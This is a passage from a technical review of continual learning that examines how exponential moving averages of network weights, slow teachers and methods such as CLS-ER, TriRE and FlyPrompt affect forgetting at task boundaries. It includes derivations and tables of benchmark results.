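Other changes are harmful but repairable. When Davari and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-10 tasks, its accuracy on the first fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on the top layers fell only 5.7 points. An earlier study had measured the similarity of those layers before and after the second task as 0.22, where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scaling. Judging by the similarity score alone would have greatly overstated how much the network had lost.

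The most serious changes make old classes harder to separate. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a mismatch between the features and the output layer from fading, in which a feature becomes weaker, and from changes in how much features overlap. A new output layer can correct a mismatch, but it can recover less if the features have faded or merged.

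The distance that features move is, by itself, a poor measure of forgetting. If the 0s lie at 1.0 and the 1s at 1.2 along the only direction that separates them, a shift of 0.1 by each toward the other can merge the two classes, while a rotation of the whole space can move them much farther without losing any information. A network whose features don't drift can still forget if training changes a shared output layer. When a method reduces drift, researchers still need to measure the network's own accuracy on old tasks to know whether it forgets less, and to fit a new output layer to know whether its features still separate the old classes.

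## How does a slowly averaged copy of a network behave at a task boundary?

If a few updates on new data can ruin a network's answers on old data, one remedy is to keep a second copy that changes more slowly. The usual choice is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the working model's weights. It starts as an identical copy, and after each training update it moves a small part of the way towards the working model:

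new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights

The decay β is a number just below 1. With β = 0.99, the average keeps 99% of its old value and takes 1% from the working model. It needs no gradients of its own, so the main overhead is memory for a second set of weights.

Applying the formula repeatedly shows what the average contains after n updates:

average = βⁿ × starting average + (1 − β) × Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱ wᵢ

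Here wᵢ stands for the working model's weights after update i, and i runs from 1 to n. The coefficients sum to 1, so the average is a weighted mean of every version of the network so far. With β = 0.99, the latest version counts for 1%, and the version from 69 updates earlier counts for half as much. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026), a paper on training language models against copies of themselves, gives the mean age of the weights in such an average, which in terms of β is β/(1 − β) updates, or 99 for β = 0.99 and 999 for β = 0.999.

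After n updates, the starting weights make up βⁿ of the average, a share that shrinks towards zero. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that the average therefore eventually loses its anchor to the original network. Even with β = 0.999, the original weights make up only about 0.7% of the average after 5,000 updates.

### Two conventions for the decay

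Some papers report the share given to the new model instead of the share given to the old average. *Exponential weight averaging as damped harmonic motion* (Patsenker, Li and Kluger, 2023) calls the new model's share α, so its α = 0.01 is the same as β = 0.99. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx, 2024) uses α for the old average's share and gives its usual range as 0.9 to 0.9999. In a slow average, the number close to 1 must be the old average's share.

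How slowly the average changes depends on the interval between updates as well as the decay. Morales-Brotons and colleagues update theirs every 16 training steps by default, and a decay of 0.99 at that interval is equivalent to about 0.9994 applied at every step.

### Mean Teacher, and fast and slow memory

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, used a weight average to train networks on datasets where most images have no label. In their method, Mean Teacher, a student network and a teacher network process the same image with different random distortions. The student is trained to predict any available labels and to match the teacher's output on every image. Only the student takes gradient steps, and the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. With labels for 250 of 73,257 images of house numbers, the error rate was 4.35%, compared with 9.69%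 when the network served as its own teacher.

Tarvainen and Valpola used a decay of 0.99 early in training and 0.999 afterwards, because the student improves quickly at first and a longer average would keep outdated weights in the teacher. Their data always come from the same distribution, so older weights are mostly less trained versions of the current ones. At a task boundary, older weights may be better than the current ones on earlier tasks, so the teacher's lag behind the student becomes useful.

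Complementary learning systems theory describes a similar arrangement, with a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning neocortex. *Continual Learning, Fast and Slow* (Pham, Liu and Hoi, 2022) describes an earlier method, CLS-ER, as applying this theory by updating its learners at different frequencies. The analogy is loose because the neocortex builds general knowledge, whereas a moving average learns nothing from the data directly and only copies the working model's weights after a delay, including any harmful changes. Pham and colleagues' own slow network is closer to the theory in this respect because it trains on new and stored images, using a loss that needs no labels.

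### When the working model jumps

Suppose the working model has settled by the end of task A, so the average has caught up with it. At the boundary, the working model jumps to a new position and stays there. After n updates, the old position has a weight of βⁿ in the average. For β = 0.99, that weight is 61% after 50 updates, 37% after 100 and 13% after 200. For β = 0.999, it is 95%, 90% and 82%, and it takes 1,000 updates to fall to 37%.

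Suppose the working model moves to a distant position for 50 updates and then returns. The average with β = 0.99 moves 39% of the way to that position before it turns back, while the average with β = 0.999 moves only 5%.

Real training probably combines both kinds of movement. *Rehearsal revealed* (Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars, 2021) plotted the path of networks that learned a second task with replay. The weights first moved in large steps towards the solution for the new task alone, then turned and moved in smaller steps along the edge of the region where loss on the stored images was low. The initial movement was therefore partly a detour and partly necessary to learn the new task.

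The averaging formula is linear, so the lasting and temporary moves can be followed separately. The table shows how far the average has moved, as a percentage of the working model's jump. The lasting move begins at the boundary and stays, while the temporary one reverses after 50 updates.

| Updates since the boundary | Lasting move, β = 0.99 | Lasting move, β = 0.999 | Temporary move, β = 0.99 | Temporary move, β = 0.999 |
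|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 39 | 5 | 39 | 5 |
| 100 | 63 | 10 | 24 | 5 |
| 200 | 87 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 500 | 99 | 39 | 0 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63 | 0 | 2 |

During the first 50 updates, the average follows a harmful detour and useful learning equally, because only the duration of a change affects how it responds. It also recovers late from the detour. At update 100, the working model has been back for 50 updates, but the average with β = 0.99 is still 24% of the way out.

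When the averaged copy moves only part of the way toward the working model's new weights, its loss on old tasks can rise much less than proportionally, because near a minimum that loss grows with the square of the distance. A copy that moves 39% of the way has only 16% of the working model's increase in loss, and one that moves 5% of the way has 0.2%.

The earlier example with two weights, a and b, shows a smoother version of the same trade-off. Without averaging, the error on the old example peaked at 0.28 around step 85. Averaging the weights along that training path with β = 0.99 lowers the peak to about 0.20 and delays it to around step 200. With β = 0.999, the peak is only about 0.06, but the average lags far behind the working model in learning the new task. A value of a = 1 would solve that task, and at step 800 the working model has reached 0.97 while the average has reached only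 0.44.

These figures are derivations from the averaging formula, not measurements of real networks.

### Matching the decay to the drop and the task

The average's memory, roughly 1/(1 − β) updates, should be long compared with the drop and short compared with the task. Suppose the average should follow no more than 20% of a temporary move that lasts D updates, and at least 80% of a lasting move by the end of a task of T updates. This requires

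βᴰ ≥ 0.8 and βᵀ ≤ 0.2

Both conditions can hold only if the task is at least about seven times as long as the drop. For a drop of 50 updates and a task of 500, β must be between roughly 0.9955 and 0.9968. If the drop is the same but the task has only 200 updates, no value of β works. De Lange and colleagues' experiments had 200 to 500 updates per task, so the range of usable values could be narrow in practice.

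Some drops last much longer. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, recovery took around 4,000 updates. In that time, an average with β = 0.999 would move 98% of the way to the working model's new position. With β = 0.9999 it would move 33% of the way, but it would need about 16,000 updates to absorb 80% of any lasting change. These figures treat the drop as one sudden move that later reverses. That is crude, since accuracy usually recovers gradually, but the difference in scale is large enough to matter.

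Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues mostly used a decay of β = 0.99 for online learning. They calculated that at the end of a task on Split-CIFAR100, 88% of the average's weight came from that task and most of the rest from the one before. They acknowledged that choosing β this way requires knowing the number of updates per task in advance, which an online learner generally doesn't know. They suggested tying the decay to how fast the data change, but did not test this.

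One partial solution is to keep several averages. Morales-Brotons and colleagues maintained five with different decays during a single training run and compared them on held-out data. A sequential learner with enough memory to store several averages could do the same, though it would need examples from its earlier tasks to choose well among the averages.

The delay is also a drawback when no task boundary is near. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, analyse it as a bias from old weights, which users accept in exchange for less noise. Their correction shifts the average further in the direction the model has moved since averaging began. This should speed up ordinary training, but at a task boundary it would presumably also move the average further into a harmful detour. *FlyPrompt* (2026), which applies moving averages to output layers in continual learning, also analyses averaging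 as a trade-off between reducing noise and following a moving target.

### Why averaging weights can work at all

Averaging two networks' weights can give different outputs from averaging their answers. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. The first unit detects x₁ and has an output weight of +1, and the second detects x₂ and has an output weight of −1. A second network has the same units in the opposite order, so it gives identical answers. When the weights are averaged, each unit detects a mixture of x₁ and x₂, but its output weight is the mean of +1 and −1, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

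In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured how often this failure occurs. They trained two copies of the same untrained network on the same data in different random orders, then tested networks along the straight line between the two results. They defined the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error at its two ends. Except for one small network trained on digits, error on the line rose to that of random guessing. But if the copies separated only after some shared training, the barrier nearly vanished. Sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet dataset needed about 20%.

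The versions of a network combined in a moving average all come from one training run, so their hidden units usually still correspond. Networks trained separately need more preparation, so *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) aligns them in a shared weight space before averaging them.

Frankle and colleagues kept the data the same, but a task boundary changes them. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, trained a network on one task and then either on the next task alone or on both together. The first task's loss stayed low along the line from the first solution to the joint one, but rose along the line to the solution for the new task alone. The low-loss lines depended on a shared starting point and on some common structure between the tasks, such as similar low-level image features.

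Replay seems close enough to joint training for this to hold. Verwimp and colleagues found that the first task's loss rose steadily along the line from the old weights to those learned with replay, even after five tasks. A mixture of the old and new weights should therefore have a first-task loss between theirs.

A moving average also includes the weights from the detour, which are not on that line. This isn't necessarily a problem, because *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) notes that the individual versions in an average don't all have to be good solutions. If training bounces between opposite sides of a valley, the average can land near the bottom. But just after a task boundary, the updates tend to push the weights in the same direction, towards the new task, so their errors don't cancel. The average is then protected mainly by its large share of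 old weights.

Averaging should therefore work worst when there is no replay, when tasks have little in common, or when a long average combines versions of the model that are very far apart. Without replay, the working model never returns to a good solution for the old tasks, and the average eventually follows it.

Batch normalisation layers can cause a further problem, because they rescale features using a recent mean and spread that may not fit the averaged weights. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that their slowest averages failed on CIFAR-100 for this reason, and that recomputing these statistics restored accuracy. At a task boundary, the correct statistics depend on which tasks' images are used to compute them, so recomputing them could be harder when few old images are available.

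### Answering with the copy, or training against it

A developer can answer queries with the averaged copy while the working model continues to train. The copy then has no influence on training, so the working model goes through the same drop as it would without the copy, which can only hide the drop from users. The method is easy to test because one training run provides both sets of answers.

The copy can instead serve as a slowly changing teacher, with an extra distillation loss that penalizes the working model for diverging from it. The copy then affects training, which could reduce the drop itself but could also slow learning of the new task.

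Patsenker and colleagues compare an ordinary moving average to a spring that pulls the average towards the working model but doesn't pull on the working model. They also propose a method in which the spring pulls on both, so it also pulls the working model's weights towards the average. A slow teacher has a similar effect, but acts through the network's outputs or features instead of directly on its weights.

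### Why a slow teacher cannot resist the first step

Like a snapshot teacher, a slow teacher gives almost no gradient at the task boundary. If the working model has settled by the end of task A, the averaged copy has caught up with it, and the two produce nearly the same output for every image.

The gap between them depends only on recent steps. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, derive a formula for this gap for a slow teacher of a language model. Their printed version leaves out one factor of β, which makes little difference when β is close to 1. For two networks that start out identical, the corrected form is

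current weights − average = β × latest step + β² × step before it + β³ × the one before that + …

Before the first step on the new task, the gap between the network and the teacher is zero, so the distillation gradient is also zero. The first step creates a gap, and distillation can only begin to oppose the change at the second step.

A model with one weight w shows how the resistance builds up. Let the new task push w with a constant force F, and let the penalty be (λ/2)(w − m)², where m is the teacher's weight. Each update is then

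w ← w + η[F − λ(w − m)]

followed by the usual update of m. With ηλ = 0.1, the steps have the following sizes, as percentages of the first step.

| Step after the boundary | Snapshot teacher | Slow teacher, β = 0.999 | Slow teacher, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 39 | 39 | 41 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.2 |

The three teachers are almost indistinguishable over the first ten steps. In that time w moves about 65% as far as it would with no teacher, so a drop that takes only ten updates could still be severe. A stronger penalty would act sooner, but no penalty changes the first step.

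Later, the snapshot stops w, while a slow teacher only slows it down, because m keeps following w. With β = 0.99, w continues indefinitely at about 9% of its original speed. This lets the working model learn the new task, but a persistent push can also carry both copies away from the old solution.

This result is also derived rather than measured, and real training differs from the derivation in several ways. The new task pushes the weights less as the network learns. The working model's weights may still be changing when task A ends, which leaves a small gap between the working model and its averaged copy at the boundary. In Mean Teacher, random distortions make the two models' outputs differ even when their weights are equal, so the gradient is not exactly zero, but that difference contains no information about the old weights.

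The delay can also hinder recovery. If the working model moves away for 50 updates and then returns, a teacher with β = 0.99 will have moved 39% of the way to the harmful position. It then pulls the working model away from the old solution, and this pull fades only as the teacher itself returns. With β = 0.999, the teacher will have moved 5% of the way, so the pull is much weaker but lasts about ten times as long.

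## Does answering with the averaged copy avoid the drop?

Answering with the averaged copy mostly avoids the drop. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tested this in 2023 by taking existing replay methods and answering test questions with a moving average of the weights. They left the methods' training unchanged, so any improvement must come from the choice of weights used for answering.

The experiments used a slimmed-down ResNet-18, trained online on three class-incremental benchmarks: Split-CIFAR10 (5 tasks, 1,000 stored images), Split-CIFAR100 (20 tasks, 2,000 stored images) and Split-MiniImagenet (20 tasks, 10,000 stored images). The network was updated three times on each batch of new images before the next batch. The decay β was 0.99 after a brief warm-up at 0.9.

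The experiments included three other replay methods besides plain replay and ER-ACE, which leaves old classes out of the loss on new images. MIR replays the stored images whose loss the next update would raise most. DER++ also stores the network's old scores for each image and trains the network to reproduce them. RAR trains repeatedly on each batch, with freshly sampled old images and random alterations each time.

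Each table cell gives the working model's mean accuracy over six runs, in percent, followed by the averaged copy's. Worst-case accuracy comes from tests on held-out images after every batch.

| Method | CIFAR10, final | CIFAR10, worst-case | CIFAR100, final | CIFAR100, worst-case | MiniImagenet, final | MiniImagenet, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 37.5 → 38.8 | 26.0 → 35.1 | 9.9 → 14.0 | 5.8 → 13.1 | 26.2 → 36.3 | 11.0 → 34.2 |
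| MIR | 40.2 → 42.7 | 17.0 → 34.5 | 10.6 → 14.9 | 6.3 → 14.3 | 27.3 → 36.1 | 9.6 → 34.0 |
| ER-ACE | 50.2 → 51.5 | 34.6 → 48.7 | 16.5 → 19.0 | 10.3 → 15.3 | 27.4 → 34.5 | 12.9 → 19.8 |
| DER++ | 51.1 → 53.1 | 17.9 → 36.4 | 18.2 → 23.2 | 4.5 → 19.7 | 18.4 → 23.3 | 4.0 → 17.8 |
| RAR | 63.0 → 67.3 | 28.2 → 60.5 | 27.6 → 35.4 | 11.8 → 32.4 | 29.1 → 38.4 | 11.4 → 35.6 |

With plain replay on Split-MiniImagenet, answering with the averaged copy raised final accuracy by 10.1 points and worst-case accuracy by 23.2. The paper prints the second gain as 13.2, which doesn't match the scores it reports. With RAR on Split-CIFAR10, final accuracy rose by 4.3 points and worst-case accuracy by 32.3. In both cases, the copy's worst-case accuracy was within 7 points of its final accuracy, which left little room for a deep drop.

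ER-ACE on Split-MiniImagenet is an exception, with a worst-case accuracy of 19.8% and a final accuracy of 34.5%. The low worst-case accuracy may reflect late learning rather than forgetting. ER-ACE learns new classes slowly and the copy lags behind it, so the copy may still be learning a task when that task ends.

Answering with the averaged copy doesn't help the working model, whose features drift as before and whose accuracy falls just as far. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues measured accuracy, not features, so their results show that the copy's predictions are steadier but not how much its features moved.

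Some of the gain in worst-case accuracy also comes from smoothing the ordinary fluctuations of small-batch training, rather than the larger drops at task boundaries. But average anytime accuracy, which doesn't depend on single low readings, also rose from 33.9% to 44.3% for plain replay on Split-MiniImagenet.

The second network takes 4 MB of memory, which is small compared with the 211 MB buffer for Split-MiniImagenet but larger than the 3 MB buffer for Split-CIFAR10. Those 4 MB could have held about 1,300 more Split-CIFAR10 images, so a comparison with a buffer that included them would have been fairer.

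### How much of the gain is specific to sequential learning?

Averaging often helps in ordinary training too, so Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also trained networks on the same data in shuffled order, with the same memory and computation. The shuffled data had no task boundaries, and averaging still raised final accuracy on Split-MiniImagenet from 29.9% to 34.9%.

The next table compares gains in final accuracy, in percentage points. RAR randomly alters its training images, so it should be compared with a shuffled run that has the same alterations.

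| Benchmark | Shuffled data | Plain replay | Shuffled data, altered images | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Split-MiniImagenet | 5.0 | 10.1 | 7.6 | 9.3 |

On Split-MiniImagenet, about half of plain replay's gain and about four fifths of RAR's therefore look like a general benefit of averaging. On Split-CIFAR10, there is no sign of an additional benefit specific to sequential learning. These estimates are rough, because the networks start from different accuracies and the two benefits may not be additive. The control also doesn't measure the effect on worst-case accuracy, since shuffled data have no earlier tasks to forget.

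Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, help to explain the general benefit of averaging. They tested it on seven ordinary training problems, including image classification, translation and speech recognition. Networks with averaged weights reached a target score in 78% of the usual number of steps. Their accuracy closely followed that of a separate run whose learning rate decayed sooner. The advantage of averaging shrank towards the end of training, when the learning rate was already low.

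An online learner usually can't plan such a decay, because it doesn't know when the data will end and it still has to learn whatever comes next. Averaging gives it some of the same benefit without slowing the working model's learning.

*Forget Forgetting* (2025) uses averaging for much the same purpose. Its method keeps a large replay memory and starts averaging only after a partial reset of the model and a warm-up period. The paper reports that averaging works especially well when there is plenty of stored data, because varied batches make the weights swing between several regions of low loss. Since the averaging starts so late, it presumably helps more by smoothing these swings than by preserving weights from before the boundary.

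### Slower learning, and a temporary peak

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues show how the copy's lag both helps and hurts when RAR moves from the second task of Split-CIFAR10 to the third. The working model's accuracy on the second task drops at once and then partly recovers, while the copy's declines smoothly to its final level. On the third task, the copy takes longer to become accurate but ends up more accurate than the working model.

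In ordinary fine-tuning of language models, Block and Zhang's correction for this lag gave faster convergence and better final performance than a plain moving average.

With plain replay and RAR, the copy's average accuracy over all tasks sometimes rose and then fell during a new task, although the working model's accuracy showed no such peak. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues attribute these peaks to two biases that briefly cancel. Just after a boundary, the copy is still biased toward the previous task's classes, while the working model is already biased toward the new ones. As the copy averages in the new weights, it passes through a point where it isn't strongly biased toward either group.

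They checked this by counting which task's classes the network chose for test images from each task. At the end of training with RAR on Split-MiniImagenet, the working model assigned many images from earlier tasks to the last task's classes. The averaged copy did this slightly less, and a version of the copy saved at its peak showed almost no bias toward the last task.

This suggests that the final scores understate what the copy can do, but a learner would need held-out images from all its tasks to recognise the peak, and enough memory to store the copy from that point as a third network. It also means that averaging doesn't reliably remove the bias towards recent classes, since how much remains depends on when the task ends.

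The timing of the peak should depend on β. With β = 0.99, weights from before the boundary fall to half the average after 69 updates, roughly a third of the way through a task on Split-CIFAR100. With β = 0.999, this takes 693 updates, more than three tasks' worth, so the copy never gets far past the balance point. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that raising β until the peak disappeared generally improved final accuracy.

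### Why the best decay depends on the task

On Split-CIFAR100, the 88% share of the average that Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues calculated for the latest task is nearly right, as are their figures of 9% and 1% for the two tasks before it. They saved about 22 versions of the network per task, one every ten updates, which implies about 220 updates. The shares are then

1 − 0.99²²⁰ = 89.0%

0.99²²⁰ × 89.0% = 9.8%

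0.99⁴⁴⁰ × 89.0% = 1.1%

Older weights together account for the remaining 0.1%. Split-CIFAR10 spreads a similar amount of training over only five tasks, so each task has about 880 updates, and by the end of a task less than 0.02% of the average comes from earlier tasks. This fits the small gains in final accuracy on that benchmark, though the copy can still smooth out a short drop.

The choice of decay greatly affected final accuracy on Split-CIFAR100, shown here in percent. The last two rows are for other ways of weighting past versions of the network.

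| Weights used to answer | Plain replay | ER-ACE | RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working model | 9.9 | 16.5 | 27.6 |
| Average, β = 0.99 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 35.4 |
| Average, β = 0.995 | 18.0 | 20.1 | 36.8 |
| Average, β = 0.999 | 18.3 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| All versions weighted equally | 13.1 | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Later versions weighted more (quadratic) | 18.2 | 18.8 | 31.5 |

The main results used β = 0.99, so a better decay would have improved them further. Equal weighting made ER-ACE and RAR worse than no averaging, probably because it includes too many early, poorly trained versions. Quadratic weighting did clearly worse than β = 0.995 with RAR, though it needs no decay and so no guess about task length.

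Raising β, which lengthens the average, improved accuracy at the end of the sequence but reduced it during the first tasks, when each new task makes up a large share of what the network should know. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest raising β as the number of old classes grows relative to the number of new ones.

Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best averaging window for ordinary training was around 1% of the run. On Split-CIFAR100, that would be about 45 updates, while β = 0.995 corresponds to a window of about 200. The two studies differ in many ways, but the much longer window suggests that a sequential learner benefits from the old weights themselves, not only because averaging reduces noise.

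### Averaging only the output layer

*FlyPrompt* (2026) applies averaging to a pretrained image network whose main layers stay frozen. For each task, it trains a small set of extra inputs, called prompts, that change the frozen layers' output. It also trains one output layer that all tasks share. During each task, it keeps two moving averages of this output layer, with β = 0.9 and 0.99, and stores them with the task's prompts.

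To classify an image, a separate component called a router first guesses which task's prompts to use. The image then goes through the current output layer and that task's two stored averages, and each class gets the highest of the three probabilities. The method replays no old images, although half of the classes can reappear in later tasks.

The table gives final accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 for three of the six pretrained networks. The first learned from the labels of ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories. The second trained further on the smaller ImageNet-1K, and the third, MoCo v3, learned without labels.

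| Output layers used | ImageNet-21K | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current layer only | 84.2 | 69.7 | 62.2 |
| Current + 0.9 | 86.4 | 77.4 | 69.8 |
| Current + 0.99 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 73.3 |
| Current + 0.999 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 66.4 |
| Current + 0.9 + 0.99 | 86.8 | 80.4 | 71.5 |
| Current + all three | 86.2 | 80.6 | 69.9 |

For all six networks, adding only the average with β = 0.999 ended 2 to 9 points below adding only the one with β = 0.99. Tasks here have a mean of about 470 updates, so at the end of a task, the output layer from before the task still makes up about 63% of the average with β = 0.999, but less than 1% with β = 0.99. For plain replay on Split-CIFAR100, β = 0.999 did slightly better than the faster averages, but there a single copy was used for all the tasks. In FlyPrompt's design, each stored average is used mainly for its own task, so retaining older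 weights is a disadvantage.

The theory in *FlyPrompt* also favours shorter windows when the target moves quickly. With a window of L = 1/(1 − β) updates, it bounds the squared error of the averaged weights, up to constant factors, by

noise²/L + (L × drift)²

The L that minimises this bound is proportional to (noise/drift)^(2/3), so if drift is eight times faster, the window should be a quarter as long. But the bounded error is the distance from the best weights for the current data. Just after a boundary, being far from those weights may be what keeps the old tasks accurate, so the formula is a poor guide to preventing the drop.

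It is also doubtful that averaging accounts for much of the improvement. With β = 0.9, the average covers only about ten updates and is nearly a plain copy of the output layer at the end of the task, yet this setting provides most of the gain. Without the separate prompts and the router, averaging alone raised final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.2% to 73.3% with the first network, and from 62.7% to 63.4% with the second. The main benefit may therefore come from keeping an old output layer for each task, so that later training can't misalign it with that task's fixed features. The decay-rate tests can't settle this because they don't include a plain copy for comparison.

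### Should training also start from the average?

A developer who uses the averaged copy only for answering may lose part of its benefit. In *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) treated the choice of weights for answering as separate from the choice of weights for starting the next task. They adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to a sequence of 20 tasks drawn from 41 datasets, and updated the average once per task instead of once per training step.

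Of the eight combinations compared, using the average for both purposes gave the best balance between learning the new datasets and keeping accuracy on 22 others that the model never trained on. With 50 and 100 tasks, this combination kept improving, while others did well at first but fell behind sharply near the end.

Unlike answering with the averaged copy, starting each task from the average changes the working model. But Udandarao and colleagues compared models between tasks, so their results can't show whether starting from the average also reduces the drop just after a boundary.

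## Does training against a slow teacher keep the working model's features in place?

Using an averaged copy of the working model as a slow teacher could reduce the working model's drift, whereas using the copy only to make predictions does not affect it. In most of the experiments below, a slow teacher made the working model more accurate by the end of training. The few direct measurements of drift show less of it with most methods, but much of the gain in accuracy may come from the output layer rather than from more stable features.

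### CLS-ER: two averages teaching one network

Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2022), in *Learning Fast, Learning Slow*, introduced CLS-ER, which adds two slow teachers to replay. Both are moving averages of the working model's weights. The "stable" model changes very slowly to preserve old tasks, and the "plastic" model changes faster to follow recent learning. All three networks start out identical. Each training step then works like this:

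1. The learner takes a batch of new images and draws a batch of stored ones.
2. Both averages score every stored image. The one that gives the correct class a higher probability supplies the target scores for that image.
3. The working model takes a gradient step on the loss below.
4. Each average moves towards the working model with a fixed probability, and otherwise stays as it is.

The loss is

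cross-entropy on new and stored images + λ × mean squared difference between the working model's scores and the target scores on stored images

Choosing targets this way requires each image's label but not its task. It should also reduce the harm when the working model's features drift temporarily and a teacher's features drift with them. If the plastic model's features drift this way on an old image, its probability for the correct class falls, and the stable model supplies the target instead.

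The random updates in step 4 slow the averages further. On Split-CIFAR10 with 200 stored images, both averages use β = 0.999, but the stable model updates with probability 0.1 and the plastic model with probability 0.3. On average, this is equivalent to updating at every step with β = 0.9999 for the stable model and β = 0.9997 for the plastic one. A task lasts about 15,600 steps, so when it ends, weights from before it still make up about 21% of the stable model and 1% of the plastic one. Arani and colleagues made the schedule random because they consider it closer to biology and because it gives the averages a more varied set of past weights.

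CLS-ER's headline accuracy is measured on the stable model, so it combines the effect of better training of the working model with the benefit of testing an averaged model. Arani and colleagues also report the working model's own accuracy, which helps to separate the two. The table shows final accuracy in percent. The last column is for a version with only one averaged model, which is used both as the teacher and for testing.

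| Benchmark | Stored images | Plain replay | CLS-ER, working model | CLS-ER, stable model | Single average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR10 | 200 | 44.8 | 50.1 | 66.2 | 61.9 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 500 | 57.7 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 70.4 |
| Split-CIFAR10 | 5,120 | 82.5 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 17.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 500 | 10.0 | 15.4 | 31.0 | 25.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5,120 | 27.4 | 41.4 | 46.7 | 45.7 |
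| Rotated-MNIST | 200 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 92.1 |

With 200 stored images on Split-CIFAR10, the stable model beat plain replay by 21.4 points, but the working model beat it by only 5.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting with the stable model's averaged weights. The comparison is rough because the scores for plain replay come from an earlier paper. The training settings were mostly the same, but on Tiny-ImageNet, CLS-ER trained for 50 epochs per task, half as many as in the earlier paper.

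On Tiny-ImageNet, the working model's lead over plain replay grew from 1.5 points with 200 stored images to 14.0 with 5,120. This may be because CLS-ER distils only on stored images. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so a buffer of 200 holds about one image per class, and matching the teacher on so few images does little to constrain the working model on other images.

Two averages did better than one on the harder benchmarks, especially with few stored images, but the second average added almost nothing on Rotated-MNIST. Arani and colleagues explain that adapting a single average to recent tasks makes it worse at old ones, and vice versa. These scores are all for the averages, so they don't show whether a second teacher helps the working model.

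How quickly the averaged models update seems to affect their own accuracy much more than that of the working model they teach. Arani and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on Split-CIFAR10 with 500 stored images. Raising the stable model's update probability from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced its accuracy from about 74% to 70%, but reduced the working model's only from about 63% to 62%. Across all 48 combinations, the working model scored between 60.6% and 64.2%, a few points above plain replay.

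CLS-ER did not always train a better working model than DER++, which distils from stored old scores and has no averaged copy. With 200 stored images on Split-CIFAR10, DER++ reached 64.9%, almost 15 points above CLS-ER's working model. DER++ also did better with the larger buffers on Split-CIFAR10 and with the two smaller ones on Tiny-ImageNet. CLS-ER's working model did better with the largest buffer on Tiny-ImageNet (41.4% to 39.0%), in most of the digit tests, and in all six tests on a version of CIFAR-100 in which classes can reappear in later tasks. The margins in those six tests are uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of scores for CLS-ER's stable model on them.

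### Later methods that reuse the average

In 2023, the three researchers who developed CLS-ER published another replay method, error sensitivity modulation, specifically to address abrupt representation drift. *Mitigating Interference in the Knowledge Continuum through Attention-Guided Incremental Learning* (2024) cites the method as related work.

*TriRE* (Vijayan, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) combines a single moving average with three stages of training on each task. First, the network learns the task, and the method selects the neurons and weights that matter most for it. The method then fine-tunes this selection at a lower learning rate, using new and stored images. Finally, it resets the unselected weights to their values from earlier in the task and retrains them to prepare them for future tasks. The moving average supplies distillation targets for stored images and is the model used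 for testing.

With 200 stored images, TriRE reached 68.2% on Split-CIFAR10 and 20.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. Vijayan and colleagues compared it with the single-average version of CLS-ER, which scored 61.9% and 17.7%. The version with two averages had scored 66.2% and 23.5%, slightly below TriRE on Split-CIFAR10 but above it on Tiny-ImageNet.

Vijayan and colleagues tested TriRE with some of its stages removed, but never without the slow teacher, so we can't tell from their results how much the teacher contributes. TriRE also requires information about when each task begins and ends, whereas CLS-ER does not.

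### An online attempt with mixed results

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues mainly used their averaged copy to answer questions, but in an appendix they also tried it as a teacher. They added a second term to the usual loss:

cross-entropy with the correct labels + weight × cross-entropy with the averaged copy's probabilities

The table shows final accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs.

| Method and benchmark | Working model, no distillation | Working model, distillation | Averaged copy, no distillation | Averaged copy, distillation |
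|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay, Split-CIFAR100 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| Plain replay, Split-MiniImagenet | 26.2 | 27.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |
| RAR, Split-CIFAR100 | 27.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 | 32.7 |
| RAR, Split-MiniImagenet | 29.1 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 33.4 |

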